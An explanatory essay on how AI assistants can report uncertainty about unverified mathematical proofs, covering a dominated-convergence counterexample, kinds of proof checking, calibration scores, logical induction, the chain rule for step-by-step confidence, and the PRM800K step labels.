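# How AI assistants should report uncertainty about their own unverified mathematical reasoning

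## What it means for a model's mathematical reasoning to be unverified

AI assistants built on large language models now write mathematical proofs on request. A proof is a chain of steps from assumptions to a conclusion, and it establishes the conclusion only if every step holds. An assistant can write a proof much faster than a person can check it, so a reader often sees the proof before anyone has checked it. A step is unverified if the model has written it but no stated check has tested it. What an assistant should tell its reader about such steps depends on what exactly is in doubt, as a small example from calculus shows.

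### A limit, an integral and a missing function

Suppose a student has a sequence of functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, all continuous on the interval [0,1], each with integral 1. At every point x the values fₙ(x) approach some number f(x); mathematicians say that the sequence converges pointwise to f. Must f have integral 1 as well? The assistant answers yes and gives a proof:

1. Each fₙ is continuous, so its integral exists, and by assumption it equals 1.
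2. Since fₙ converges pointwise to f, dominated convergence gives ∫f = lim ∫fₙ.
3. The right-hand side is the limit of the sequence 1, 1, 1, …, so ∫f = 1.

The dominated convergence theorem allows this exchange of limit and integral if there is a single function g, with a finite integral, such that |fₙ(x)| ≤ g(x) for every n and every x. The assistant never gave such a function.

It could not have given one, because the claim is false. The analysis lesson *8.1. Pointwise Convergence* works through a counterexample: fₙ(x) = max(n − n²|x − 1/n|, 0). For n ≥ 2, the graph is a tent with base [0, 2/n] and height n, so its area is ½ × 2/n × n = 1. But fₙ(0) = 0 for every n, and at any x > 0, fₙ(x) = 0 once 2/n drops below x. So the limit f is zero everywhere, and its integral is 0.

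We can also see directly why no g works. Between 1/(n+1) and 1/n, the n-th tent is at least n²/(n+1) high. That interval has length 1/(n(n+1)), so if g lies above all the tents, the area under g there is at least n/(n+1)². The sum of these areas over n grows without bound, much as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does.

### Four separate questions

A reader of the assistant's proof may want to know whether the theorem is true, whether each step follows, whether the proof is complete, or what anyone has checked. These questions can have different answers. If the student's question also assumed that no fₙ ever exceeds 10 in absolute value, the theorem would be true (with Lebesgue's version of the integral), because the constant function g = 10 meets the condition. The assistant's three steps could stay word for word the same, but the fatal error in them would become a gap, which is a step whose conclusion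 may be true but whose justification is missing or incomplete.

| Claim and argument | Is the theorem true? | Does each step follow? | Is the proof complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim, no g given | No | No, the exchange fails | No |
| Functions bounded by 10, assistant offers g(x) = 1/x | Yes | No, this g has infinite integral | No |
| Functions bounded by 10, no g given | Yes | Yes | No, there is a gap |
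| Functions bounded by 10, assistant offers g = 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A complete, valid proof establishes that its theorem is true, but an argument for a true theorem can still be invalid. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) cites earlier findings that leading models often reach the correct final answer without a valid argument for it, so a reader can learn little about a proof by checking only its final answer.

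Human proofs often have gaps too. In *LeanSide* (2026), a study of a system that helps people check proofs written in ordinary language, experts graded 137 proofs by participants. They found 56 fully correct and 57 with at least one wrong step. The other 24 contained only correct steps but were incomplete, so neither "right" nor "wrong" would describe them accurately.

The line between a gap and an error is partly a matter of convention. One grading prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) casts the grading model as someone "who pretends not to know much math" and forbids it to fill in gaps. The prompt also lists the unjustified application of a theorem as a fault, so a grader following it should object to the missing g even in the bounded case, where a more lenient reader would supply g = 10 and read on.

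The table has no column for what has been checked, because a reader can't tell that from the text of a proof. Even the complete argument in the last row is unverified until someone or something has tested it. To report what has been checked, an assistant has to give a verification status, a statement of which checks the argument has passed and who or what made them.

### Kinds of check

The easiest check is for the same model to reread its argument. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) explains that grading a proof seems easier than finding one, so a model should be better at grading than at solving. The model is supposed to grade in a fresh session, where it can't see its earlier working. When it rereads the limit argument this way, it might ask the obvious question about g. It might also accept the argument again, since a model that cited the theorem without its condition may overlook that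 condition a second time.

A second model was trained differently, so it may catch errors the first one missed. Nature reports that many mathematicians now run their own text past language models, and that the models are useful but miss many errors and flag some that do not exist. Different models can also make the same mistake. In an older Scientific American article, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician describes a subtle error about infinite-dimensional categories that every model the writer asked had made. Newer models may well avoid that error, but two models that learned from much the same literature still do not provide independent checks.

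Numerical and code tests check a claim on particular cases without checking the argument for it. One bad case is enough to refute a general claim, so a program that tried the tents would refute the student's. Agreement on the cases tried doesn't prove the claim, however. If the program had tried fₙ(x) = 1 + sin(2πx)/n instead, every integral, including the limit's, would have come out as 1, and the false claim would have passed the test. The test itself can also be faulty. A program that estimates area by sampling the midpoints of 100 equal slices returns 0 for the tent with n = 1000, because that tent ends at 0.002 and the first midpoint is at 0.005. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in attempts at open problems, where the numerical evidence for an inequality had a safety margin that shrank to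 nothing at extreme values of the parameters.

Review by expert readers is still the usual standard in mathematics, and experts catch errors that others miss. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at First Proof, a challenge made up of ten research-level problems. OpenAI at first thought the proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but concluded it was wrong after the organizers' commentary and further analysis by outside mathematicians (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Experts also miss errors. The mathematician Andrew Granville told Live Science, for *Proof by intimidation*, that some famous papers are wrong because of small slips of language, and he suspects problems in other well-known proofs.

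The strictest of these checks is a proof assistant, software such as Lean that checks a proof written in a formal language step by step. In Lean's standard library, the dominated convergence theorem takes the function g as an input, along with proofs that it has a finite integral and bounds the sequence, so Lean would reject the assistant's exchange step. But Lean certifies only the formal statement that somebody typed in. Khaitan and colleagues had a model work on open conjectures, and their wording of one accidentally allowed a parameter to be zero, which made the equation trivial. The model solved the problem as worded, and Lean accepted the proof. The team rightly counted the attempt as a failure, because it didn't answer the question they had meant to ask.

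A reader learns very little from the word "checked" alone, because an assistant could truthfully use it after either rereading a limit argument or putting it through Lean.

### Scoring stated confidence

When a check is missing or weak, an assistant can still say how likely it thinks a claim is to be right. Testing these estimates requires comparing many of them with how often the claims turn out to be right. If the assistant gives the limit theorem a 90% chance of being true and it turns out false, the assistant may have judged badly, or the theorem may be one of the roughly one in ten claims expected to be false at that confidence.

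Calibration and discrimination are the two properties of stated confidence that matter. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often claims are right, so about 80% of the claims given 80% confidence turn out right. Discrimination means giving higher confidence to right claims than to wrong ones. Suppose an assistant makes ten mathematical claims. It gives five of them 90% confidence, and four are right. It gives the other five 60%, and two are right.

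The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A lower score is better. At 90%, each of the four right claims adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 0.85. At 60%, each of the two right claims adds 0.16 and each of the three wrong ones adds 0.36, for a total of 1.40. The sum for all ten claims is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225.

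Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes the method: sort the claims into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the claims. The 90% bin was right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.10, and the 60% bin was right 40% of the time, a gap of 0.20. Each bin holds half the claims, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. This figure is fragile with so few claims. If one more of the 60% claims had been right, it would have dropped to 0.05. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers the name "estimated calibration error" because the number comes from a sample.

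The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right claim had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The six right claims and four wrong ones here form 24 pairs. The right claim has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

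It helps to keep the ten outcomes fixed and change only what the assistant said.

| Confidence the assistant states | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five claims, 60% for five | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 80% for the same first five, 40% for the rest | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |

An assistant that gives every claim 60% is perfectly calibrated on this batch, since six of the ten were right, but its estimates don't help someone decide which claim to check first. Lowering overconfident estimates to 80% and 40% fixes their calibration without changing how they rank the claims. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, so it is a good overall measure but a poor way to tell which of the two needs fixing.

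Real models can be much more poorly calibrated than this. Khaitan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. After the team removed problems that were already solved or badly worded, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only 9, or about 10%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% on every problem.

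Even that comparison makes the model's forecasts look better than they were. The medical statistics paper *Risk prediction for individual patients* points out that the score of an uninformative forecast depends on how common the event is, and for an event that happens 10% of the time it is only 0.09. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, almost the same as in the ten-claim example, so the forecasts were still of some use for choosing which problems to try. They predicted whether the model would find a proof at all. The model's confidence in a step it has already written is a different quantity, and could be more or less reliable.

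### Why the question is pressing

Textbook exercises have answer keys that eventually expose an overconfident assistant, but models now also solve open problems, which have none. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that a single internal model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, along with more than 100 other long-standing questions. Some of what such systems write is nevertheless wrong. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted three proofs withdrawn within four days among the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released that October.

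Models present right and wrong arguments in the same fluent prose. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, warns that automated techniques can produce plausible but incorrect arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. It extends this warning to formal proofs, where the difficulty is in translating between human and computer versions of a concept. Readers could once use the writing as a rough guide to correctness, because someone who could write like an expert had usually done an expert's checking. The writing is now a much weaker guide, so readers have to rely more on actual checking, but Scientific American reports that journal editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet.

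## How a mathematical claim can have a probability

The student's limit theorem is false, because the tents are a counterexample, and it was false before any assistant gave it a 90% chance of being true. When a weather forecaster says 90%, the atmosphere could still develop in more than one way. A mathematical claim can turn out only one way, so it isn't obvious what the assistant's 90% refers to, or what could make it a better answer than 60%.

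### Logical omniscience

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates two kinds of doubt using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Suppose we know which program it runs. We might be unsure of the output because a coin toss we didn't see decided the input. Or we might know that the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, but not have done the calculation ourselves. Thinking alone can settle the doubt about the digit, but not the doubt about the coin. Doubt about the digit is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a claim whose truth the axioms already fix but the reasoner has not worked out.

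Ordinary probability theory requires any mathematical claim that can be proved or disproved to have a probability of 1 or 0. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, the axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove it, so B follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who obeys the rule must then be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the same reasoning applied to its negation gives B a probability of 0. The natural answer, 10%, breaks the rule either way. Philosophers call this demand for certainty logical omniscience, and the statistician I. J. Good had noticed the difficulty by 1950.

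The usual defence of the rules is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept one by one, given the probabilities they state, but that together lose money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that people whose probabilities break the rules can be offered such a set. Avoiding every sure loss is too strict a standard for mathematics, because a person would have to know every logical fact that a bookie might know. If someone gives a theorem a probability of 50%, for example, a bookie with a proof can pay them 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the theorem is true, and is certain to win. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with this objection.

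People can reason sensibly about mathematical facts they don't know. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, gives the example of someone who is more confident that the 12th digit of π is greater than 3 than that it is smaller. Six of the ten digits are greater than 3 and three are smaller, so 60% and 30% would be reasonable figures for someone who hasn't looked it up. Schwarz also warns that "credence" is a theoretical term. We observe how people talk, bet and play chess, and we need a theory to derive numbers from that behavior.

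### Asking for less

*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012), first published in 1967, starts from a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. The theory of personal probability would require this person to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking ties the rules to what the person knows. They must give a logical truth probability 1 once they know that it is a logical truth, and they must respect an implication once they have recognized it. Until then they are free to doubt, and a bookie who exploits a fact they didn't know has not shown them to be irrational.

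The logician Haim Gaifman took a related approach in a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources. Gaifman assigned probabilities to a limited set of sentences at a time, and required the probabilities to be consistent only with the logical relations that limited deduction could reveal.

The relaxed rules make room for doubt, but they require only consistency with known facts, which still permits some very odd opinions. Take the ten claims that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 0, 1, and so on up to 9. Someone who knows that exactly one of them is true must give them probabilities that add up to 1. Giving each claim 10% meets this requirement, but so does giving 91% to the digit 9 and 1% to each of the others, which nobody should do without a reason. The relaxed rules don't determine which probabilities to give before the relevant proof or calculation is available.

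### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposes a test case that has a definite best answer. Benford's law is the observation that in many collections of numbers, the leading digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, for d = 1 and about 0.05 for d = 9. Powers of 3 provably follow the law. Each multiplication by 3 adds log₁₀ 3 to the base-10 logarithm, and the fractional parts of these logarithms spread evenly between 0 and 1. A power of 3 begins with a 1 exactly when that fractional part is below log₁₀ 2. Six of the first 20 powers begin with a 1, starting with 19,683.

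The Benford test uses powers of 3 that are far too large to compute. In its notation, 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. With a third arrow, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion 3s. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know its first digit. For each n, an algorithm must assign a probability to the claim that the number with n arrows begins with a 1. It passes if it answers within a set time limit and its probabilities approach log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30103 as n grows.

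Although each claim is either true or false, 0.30 is a better answer than 0.50 if about 30% of the claims are true. Always answering 0.30 then gives an average Brier score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.50 because lower scores are better.

The right answer, 0.30, rests on an unproved assumption. If a fast program could pick out values of n for which a leading 1 was more common, 0.30 would be too low for those values. The paper therefore assumes that no such program exists. More exactly, it assumes that if a program of k bits selects claims within the time limit, then among the first m claims it selects (for m of at least 3), the share of true ones differs from log₁₀ 2 by less than c·k·√(log log m)/√m, where c is a fixed constant. Real coin flips with the same bias would stay within this bound, so the claims look like coin flips to a reasoner with limited time.

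The paper's algorithm has to learn the number 0.30103 from the claims it has had time to settle, whereas anyone could pass the test by typing that number into a program. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds the right frequency for every sequence of claims that looks like a biased coin in this sense.

### Inductive coherence

The probabilities of related claims should also be consistent with one another before the claims are proved. Earlier work asked for coherence in the limit, which means that after unlimited thought, every theorem should have probability 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive claims is true should equal the sum of their probabilities. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) shows that an algorithm could meet this standard even if it gave a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it found a proof and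 then switched to 1. An assistant could likewise meet it by making up its confidence figures and correcting each one after somebody had checked the proof.

Their replacement, inductive coherence, sets three conditions on the probabilities at stage n:

- The probability of a plain contradiction approaches 0.
- If a program quickly writes out a sequence of claims, each of which provably implies the next, the probability of the n-th claim settles down to a limit.
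- If a program quickly writes out triples of claims, and for each triple there is a proof that exactly one of the three is true (though perhaps no proof of which one), the three probabilities for the n-th triple approach a sum of 1.

"Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. These conditions imply that if a program can quickly list theorems, their probabilities approach 1, however long the proofs are and even if finding them would take far longer. But the conditions don't involve frequencies, so they don't explain why 0.30 is the right answer in the Benford test.

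### Logical induction

Logical induction meets both demands with one condition about betting, which keeps the idea of the Dutch book but limits what the bookies can compute. The set-up has four parts.

1. A slow, reliable process lists theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
2. Every mathematical sentence has a share, worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
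3. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30%.
4. Traders see the prices up to and including today's, and place orders. A trader can follow any strategy that a program can work out in time polynomial in n, as long as the size of its orders varies continuously with the prices.

Suppose the reasoner prices "the number with n arrows begins with a 1" at 30 cents and "the number with n arrows does not begin with a 1" at 60 cents. A trader buys one share of each for 90 cents. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the pair is worth $1, and the trader gains 10 cents without knowing which one it is. If the reasoner repeats the mistake every day with a new n, the trader is $100 ahead after 1,000 days and has never been behind. If the second price had been 70 cents, the pair would have cost $1 and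 the trader would have gained nothing.

Some trades are risky at first. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the theorem joins the list on day 20. A trader who buys one share a day has spent $9.50 by the end of day 19, and nothing on the list yet rules out that the shares are worthless. From day 20 every share is worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

The definition of exploitation covers both traders. Each day, a trader's cash and shares have a value for every way of labelling sentences "true" or "false" that is consistent with the list so far under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner whose prices meet the criterion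 a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable reasoner that can hold out against all these traders at once. Their algorithm limits each trader's losses with a budget and merges all the traders into one, giving smaller and smaller weights to those further down the list. On day n it searches for prices at which the merged trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices always exist because the orders vary continuously with the prices. The merged trader's total gains stay below $1, so it can't exploit the market. No single trader can either, because if one could, the merged trader could too.

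### What the theorems guarantee

Several theorems about logical inductors are relevant to what a reasoner can report about its own mathematics. They all concern sequences of claims φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write down in polynomial time, and compare φₙ with the probability the inductor assigns it on day n.

The price approaches $1 if every φₙ is a theorem, however long the proofs are, and $0 if every φₙ is disprovable. The paper's example is a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Each individual case can be proved by running the program and checking its output. A logical inductor comes to price the n-th case near $1 by day n, perhaps long before the program would finish running. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could begin to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying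 enough of them.

Other sequences mix true and false claims with no usable pattern. Suppose each claim φₙ can be proved or disproved, and the long-run share of true claims is the same number p on every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can pick out, even a rule that uses the prices. Then the price approaches p. If nobody can efficiently predict remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Under the Benford paper's assumption, the same reasoning gives a price of 30 cents for the claim that a number's first digit is 1.

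Calibration comes with more conditions. Again, each φₙ must be provable or disprovable, and infinitely many of them must be priced between two fixed values, say 75 and 85 cents. Consider the share of true claims among those priced in that range, with claims priced very near the edges counted only in part. If this share converges as n grows, its limit is somewhere from 75% to 85%. If it doesn't converge, it still returns infinitely often to that range, or as close to it as you like.

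A reasoner can assign reasonable probabilities and still have a poor record. Suppose a remote digit of π decides one claim, another digit decides the next 10, another the next 100, and so on. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give every claim 50%. But if one digit makes a billion claims true, the reasoner's record will look badly calibrated for a long time. Similarly, if a single misunderstanding affected hundreds of its answers, an assistant's record would contain much less evidence than the number of answers suggests.

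Prompt feedback removes this problem. Suppose we score the reasoner only on certain days, and we can compute whether each scored claim is true in time roughly proportional to the number of the next scored day. Then the average difference between price and truth approaches 0, even with clusters. The schedule of days must itself be efficient to compute, and any rule for choosing among those days may depend on the prices only in a way that is continuous and efficient to compute.

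A reasoner's prices are the outputs of a computation, so a statement about them is also a mathematical claim and has its own price. One such statement is that today's price for φₙ lies between aₙ and bₙ, where the two bounds come from an efficient rule that may depend continuously on the prices. For any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to 0, there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, that satisfy two conditions. If the price of φₙ is inside the range by more than δₙ, the statement's price is above 1 − εₙ. If the price of φₙ is outside the range by more than δₙ, the statement's price is below εₙ.

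The theorem does not apply when the price is within δₙ of a bound, and this exception allows for paradoxical sentences. One example is a sentence stating that its own price today is below 50 cents, which is true if the price is below 50 cents and false otherwise. A logical inductor's price for such sentences approaches 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it is on.

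So a reasoner can have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. But an assistant could accurately report that it is 90% confident in the limit theorem even though the theorem is false.

### From the limit to today's proof

All these guarantees hold in the limit, and none specifies when a price becomes accurate. For each theorem there is a day after which its price stays above 99 cents, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule can find such a day for every theorem and every threshold below $1. Such a rule would let us decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which no general method can do. They also prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on a finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. You could set every price to 0 on day 23, for example, and the criterion would still hold. So a reader who asks about one proof on one day can't tell from the criterion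 whether that day's price is reliable.

The algorithm is also extremely slow, and its inventors say it is not for practical use. The theory doesn't imply that a language model's percentages come close to meeting the criterion, and the forecasts that Khaitan and colleagues collected suggest that they can fall far short. Suppose a trader had sold one share in each of the 87 forecasts at the model's own price, with each share paying $1 if the model resolved the conjecture. The trader would have taken in about $53.70 and paid out $9. This would have required no knowledge of geometry, only a suspicion that the model was overconfident. It isn't exploitation in the technical sense, which requires profits without limit, but that difference would matter little to someone using the forecasts.

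The theory is still useful because it gives the percentage a meaning. The probability of a mathematical claim gives the fair betting odds for a reasoner who has done a certain amount of computing. It can change when the reasoner thinks for longer, even without new observations, and it can differ between two careful reasoners who have done different amounts of work. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) models fair bets on unproved statements and similarly concludes that some subjectivity would be inherent in what the mathematician Doron Zeilberger calls "semi-rigorous proofs".

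A single outcome can't show that 90% was the wrong figure, but we can group an assistant's claims by subject, length or type of argument and look for a steady bias. If an efficient way of grouping them reveals one, a trader could have made money from it, and the assistant should have given different numbers. A finite record provides only statistical evidence of bias, but that is enough to judge some percentages better than others.

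### Belief in a theorem and belief in its proof

The probabilities discussed so far are for theorems. A reader who has a proof may also want the probability that the proof itself is valid. If a proof is valid, its theorem is true, so the probability that the proof is valid can't be higher than the probability that the theorem is true, but it can be much lower.

Suppose an assistant claims that n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 for every whole number n, and argues as follows. The expression factors as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1) × (n² + 1). The first three factors are consecutive numbers, so one of them is divisible by 3 and at least one is even, which makes the product divisible by 6. If n is divisible by 5, so is the product. Otherwise, n² + 1 is divisible by 5. In both cases, the product is divisible by 30.

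The theorem is true, but the last step is false. For n = 1, n² + 1 is 2, and in general n² + 1 is divisible by 5 only when n leaves a remainder of 2 or 3 on division by 5. When the remainder is 1 or 4, the factor of 5 comes from n − 1 or n + 1.

Say the assistant hasn't noticed the error, but has tested the theorem for every n up to 1,000. It might reasonably give the theorem 99% and the proof 70%. That leaves 29% for the possibility that the theorem is true and the proof is invalid. If the assistant then learns only that the proof is invalid, its probability for the theorem should become 0.29/0.30, or about 97%. The theorem hardly needed the proof. (The tests alone could have settled the matter. The remainder of n⁵ − n on division by 30 depends only on the remainder of n, so checking n = 0 to 29 covers every case.)

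The student's limit theorem had no such independent support. If the assistant had given that theorem a 90% probability of being true and its proof an 88% probability of being valid, then learning that the proof was invalid should have lowered the theorem's probability to 0.02/0.12, or about 17%. Theorems at 90% and 99% look similar in a report, but an invalid proof would greatly lower the probability of the first and barely change that of the second.

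Which probability matters depends on the reader. An engineer who needs the divisibility fact can use the 99% for the theorem. A mathematician who wants to adapt the argument to n⁷ − n needs the 70% for the argument, and the theorem's higher figure would be misleading. A logical inductor is an extreme case, since it can assign a theorem a probability near 1 without a proof.

The two probabilities also differ in how hard they are to refine. Proving or refuting a theorem can take any amount of work, but a computer can check a fully formal proof in time that depends mainly on the proof's length. Whether a proof in ordinary prose is valid is less clear-cut, because readers disagree about which gaps matter. Such a proof is still valid only if every step is, so the probability that it is valid tends to fall as it gets longer, even though the theorem may be no less likely to be true.

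## From confidence in each step to confidence in the whole proof

An assistant can be nearly sure of each step in a proof and still have good reason to doubt the whole. How much doubt is warranted depends on the number of steps and on whether errors tend to occur together.

### The chain rule

Number the steps from 1 to n, and let Vᵢ be the claim that step i follows from the assumptions and the earlier steps. For two steps, the definition of conditional probability gives

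P(V₁ and V₂) = P(V₁) × P(V₂ | V₁),

where P(V₂ | V₁) is the probability that step 2 is valid if step 1 is. For a third step, we can treat "V₁ and V₂" as one claim and apply the definition again, which adds the factor P(V₃ | V₁ and V₂). Carrying on to step n gives the chain rule:

P(every step valid) = P(V₁) × P(V₂ | V₁) × … × P(Vₙ | V₁ and … and Vₙ₋₁).

If every factor is 0.99, a 20-step proof is valid with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. With 50 steps and factors of 0.98, the probability is about 0.36, so the proof is more likely to be flawed than valid even though no single step looks doubtful.

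Each factor is conditional on every earlier step being right. An assistant that looks at step 14 by itself may instead give P(V₁₄), which also covers cases where an earlier step is wrong. Multiplying these unconditional probabilities is correct if errors are independent, meaning that an error in one step does not change the probability of errors in other steps.

Without any assumption about dependence, we can still put bounds on the answer. The chance that at least one step is flawed can't exceed the sum of the chances for the separate steps, which for 20 steps at 0.99 is 20 × 0.01 = 0.20. The proof also can't be more likely to be valid than its weakest step. If pᵢ is the probability that step i is valid, then

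1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] ≤ P(every step valid) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

The probability that the 20-step proof is correct therefore lies between 0.80 and 0.99. It is 0.80 if no proof ever has more than one flawed step, so that 20 in 100 such proofs contain a flaw. It is 0.99 if flawed steps always occur together, so that one proof in 100 is wrong at every step and the rest are correct. For 50 steps at 0.98, the range is 0 to 0.98, so a reader learns almost nothing from the step figures alone.

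### Errors with a common cause

Real errors usually fall between these extremes. Suppose 80% of an assistant's proofs are on familiar subjects and contain no errors. The other 20% are on unfamiliar subjects, and each step in them is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Overall, 99% of the assistant's steps are right. The share of its 20-step proofs that are fully valid is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.87, compared with 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, if errors were independent across all steps. But a reader who knows that the subject is unfamiliar to the assistant should use 0.95²⁰, which is about 0.36.

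Simply multiplying the confidence in each step can give far too low a figure when several steps depend on the same lemma. Say the assistant is 90% sure of a lemma, and five later steps depend on it but are otherwise certain. If it marks each of those steps down to 90% because the lemma might be false, the product of the six figures is 0.53. The chain rule gives 0.90, because once we assume the lemma, the other five factors are all 1. The assistant should count its doubt about the lemma once, at the step that introduces it.

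Some flaws are easy to repair. The earlier argument that 30 divides n⁵ − n relied on a false claim about n² + 1, but a reader could replace that step and keep the rest. Suppose half of an assistant's flawed steps were repairable in this way, and a proof had 20 independent steps, each with a 0.99 probability of being correct. The probability that the proof is valid or repairable would be 0.995²⁰, or about 0.90, and the probability that it is valid as written would be about 0.82.

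Averaging confidence across steps can hide the step most likely to be wrong. Suppose one proof has 19 steps at 0.999 and one at 0.60, while another has 20 steps at about 0.979. Both average 0.98. However the errors are related, the probability that the whole proof is correct lies between 0.58 and 0.60 for the first proof and between 0.58 and 0.98 for the second. If errors are independent, confirming the doubtful step raises confidence in the first proof from 0.59 to 0.98, while confirming any one step of the second raises it only from 0.65 to 0.67. In *Confidence over Time*, Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) object on similar grounds to methods that reduce a chain of reasoning to one score, since these ignore how confidence changes along the way.

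### Hume's endless doubts

David Hume used a similar argument to reach a much more radical conclusion. In the section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) on skepticism about reason (1.4.1), he observed that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes. Merchants can't be as sure of a long sum as of a single addition, so Hume argued that even a demonstration gives us only probability. The chain rule supports his argument up to this point.

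Hume then applied the same doubt to our judgment of the proof. After deciding that a proof is probably right, we should lower our confidence because that decision is also fallible. The corrected judgment is fallible too, so we should lower our confidence again, and so on forever. Hume argued that this would leave us with no confidence at all. He didn't expect anyone to live this way, because he thought nature makes us form beliefs regardless of the argument.

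Doubt about an estimate isn't in itself a reason to lower it. Suppose an assistant gives a proof a 90% chance of being valid, but thinks the true rate for proofs of this kind could be 95% or 85%, with equal probability. The probability that the proof is valid is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85, which is still 0.90. The assistant should lower it only if it has some reason to think the estimate is too high, such as a record of overconfidence. It shouldn't multiply the 90% by its confidence in that figure, as it would multiply the probabilities of the steps, because the proof's validity depends on every step but not on whether the estimate is right.

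Even an endless series of reductions need not bring confidence to zero. If each new doubt is a tenth of the one before, confidence becomes 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × …, which never falls below 0.89. It would fall to zero only if the doubts added up to infinity. Checking a proof again can also increase confidence, as Hume acknowledged of mathematicians who go over their own work. If valid proofs pass a check more often than flawed ones do, a pass is evidence that the proof is valid.

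### What the annotators of PRM800K labelled

To use the chain rule, an assistant needs a probability for each step. Researchers have tried to get step scores from process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution and not only its final answer. These models learn from labelled steps, so the meaning of a score depends on what the labels meant.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, an influential dataset of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, which covered 12,000 mathematics problems. Annotators marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. They marked it positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise. A negative label therefore did not always mean a logical error, since a valid step was also marked negative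 if its calculation was hard to verify.

For most of the data, annotators stopped at the first negative step, so they labeled a step only if every earlier step had passed, as the chain rule requires. Lightman and colleagues therefore multiplied the step probabilities and defined the product as the probability that every step was correct.

The sample was far from typical, however. To make the labels more informative, the team mostly chose solutions that their current scoring model rated highly despite a wrong final answer. About 73% of the labelled steps were correct, but only 14% of the solutions reached the right answer. A scorer trained on these labels could rank steps well and still give inaccurate probabilities for ordinary solutions. Lightman and colleagues noticed that their largest scorer leaned slightly towards positive labels, so when they used it to label data for smaller models,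 they counted a step as wrong if the scorer gave a negative label more than a 20% chance.

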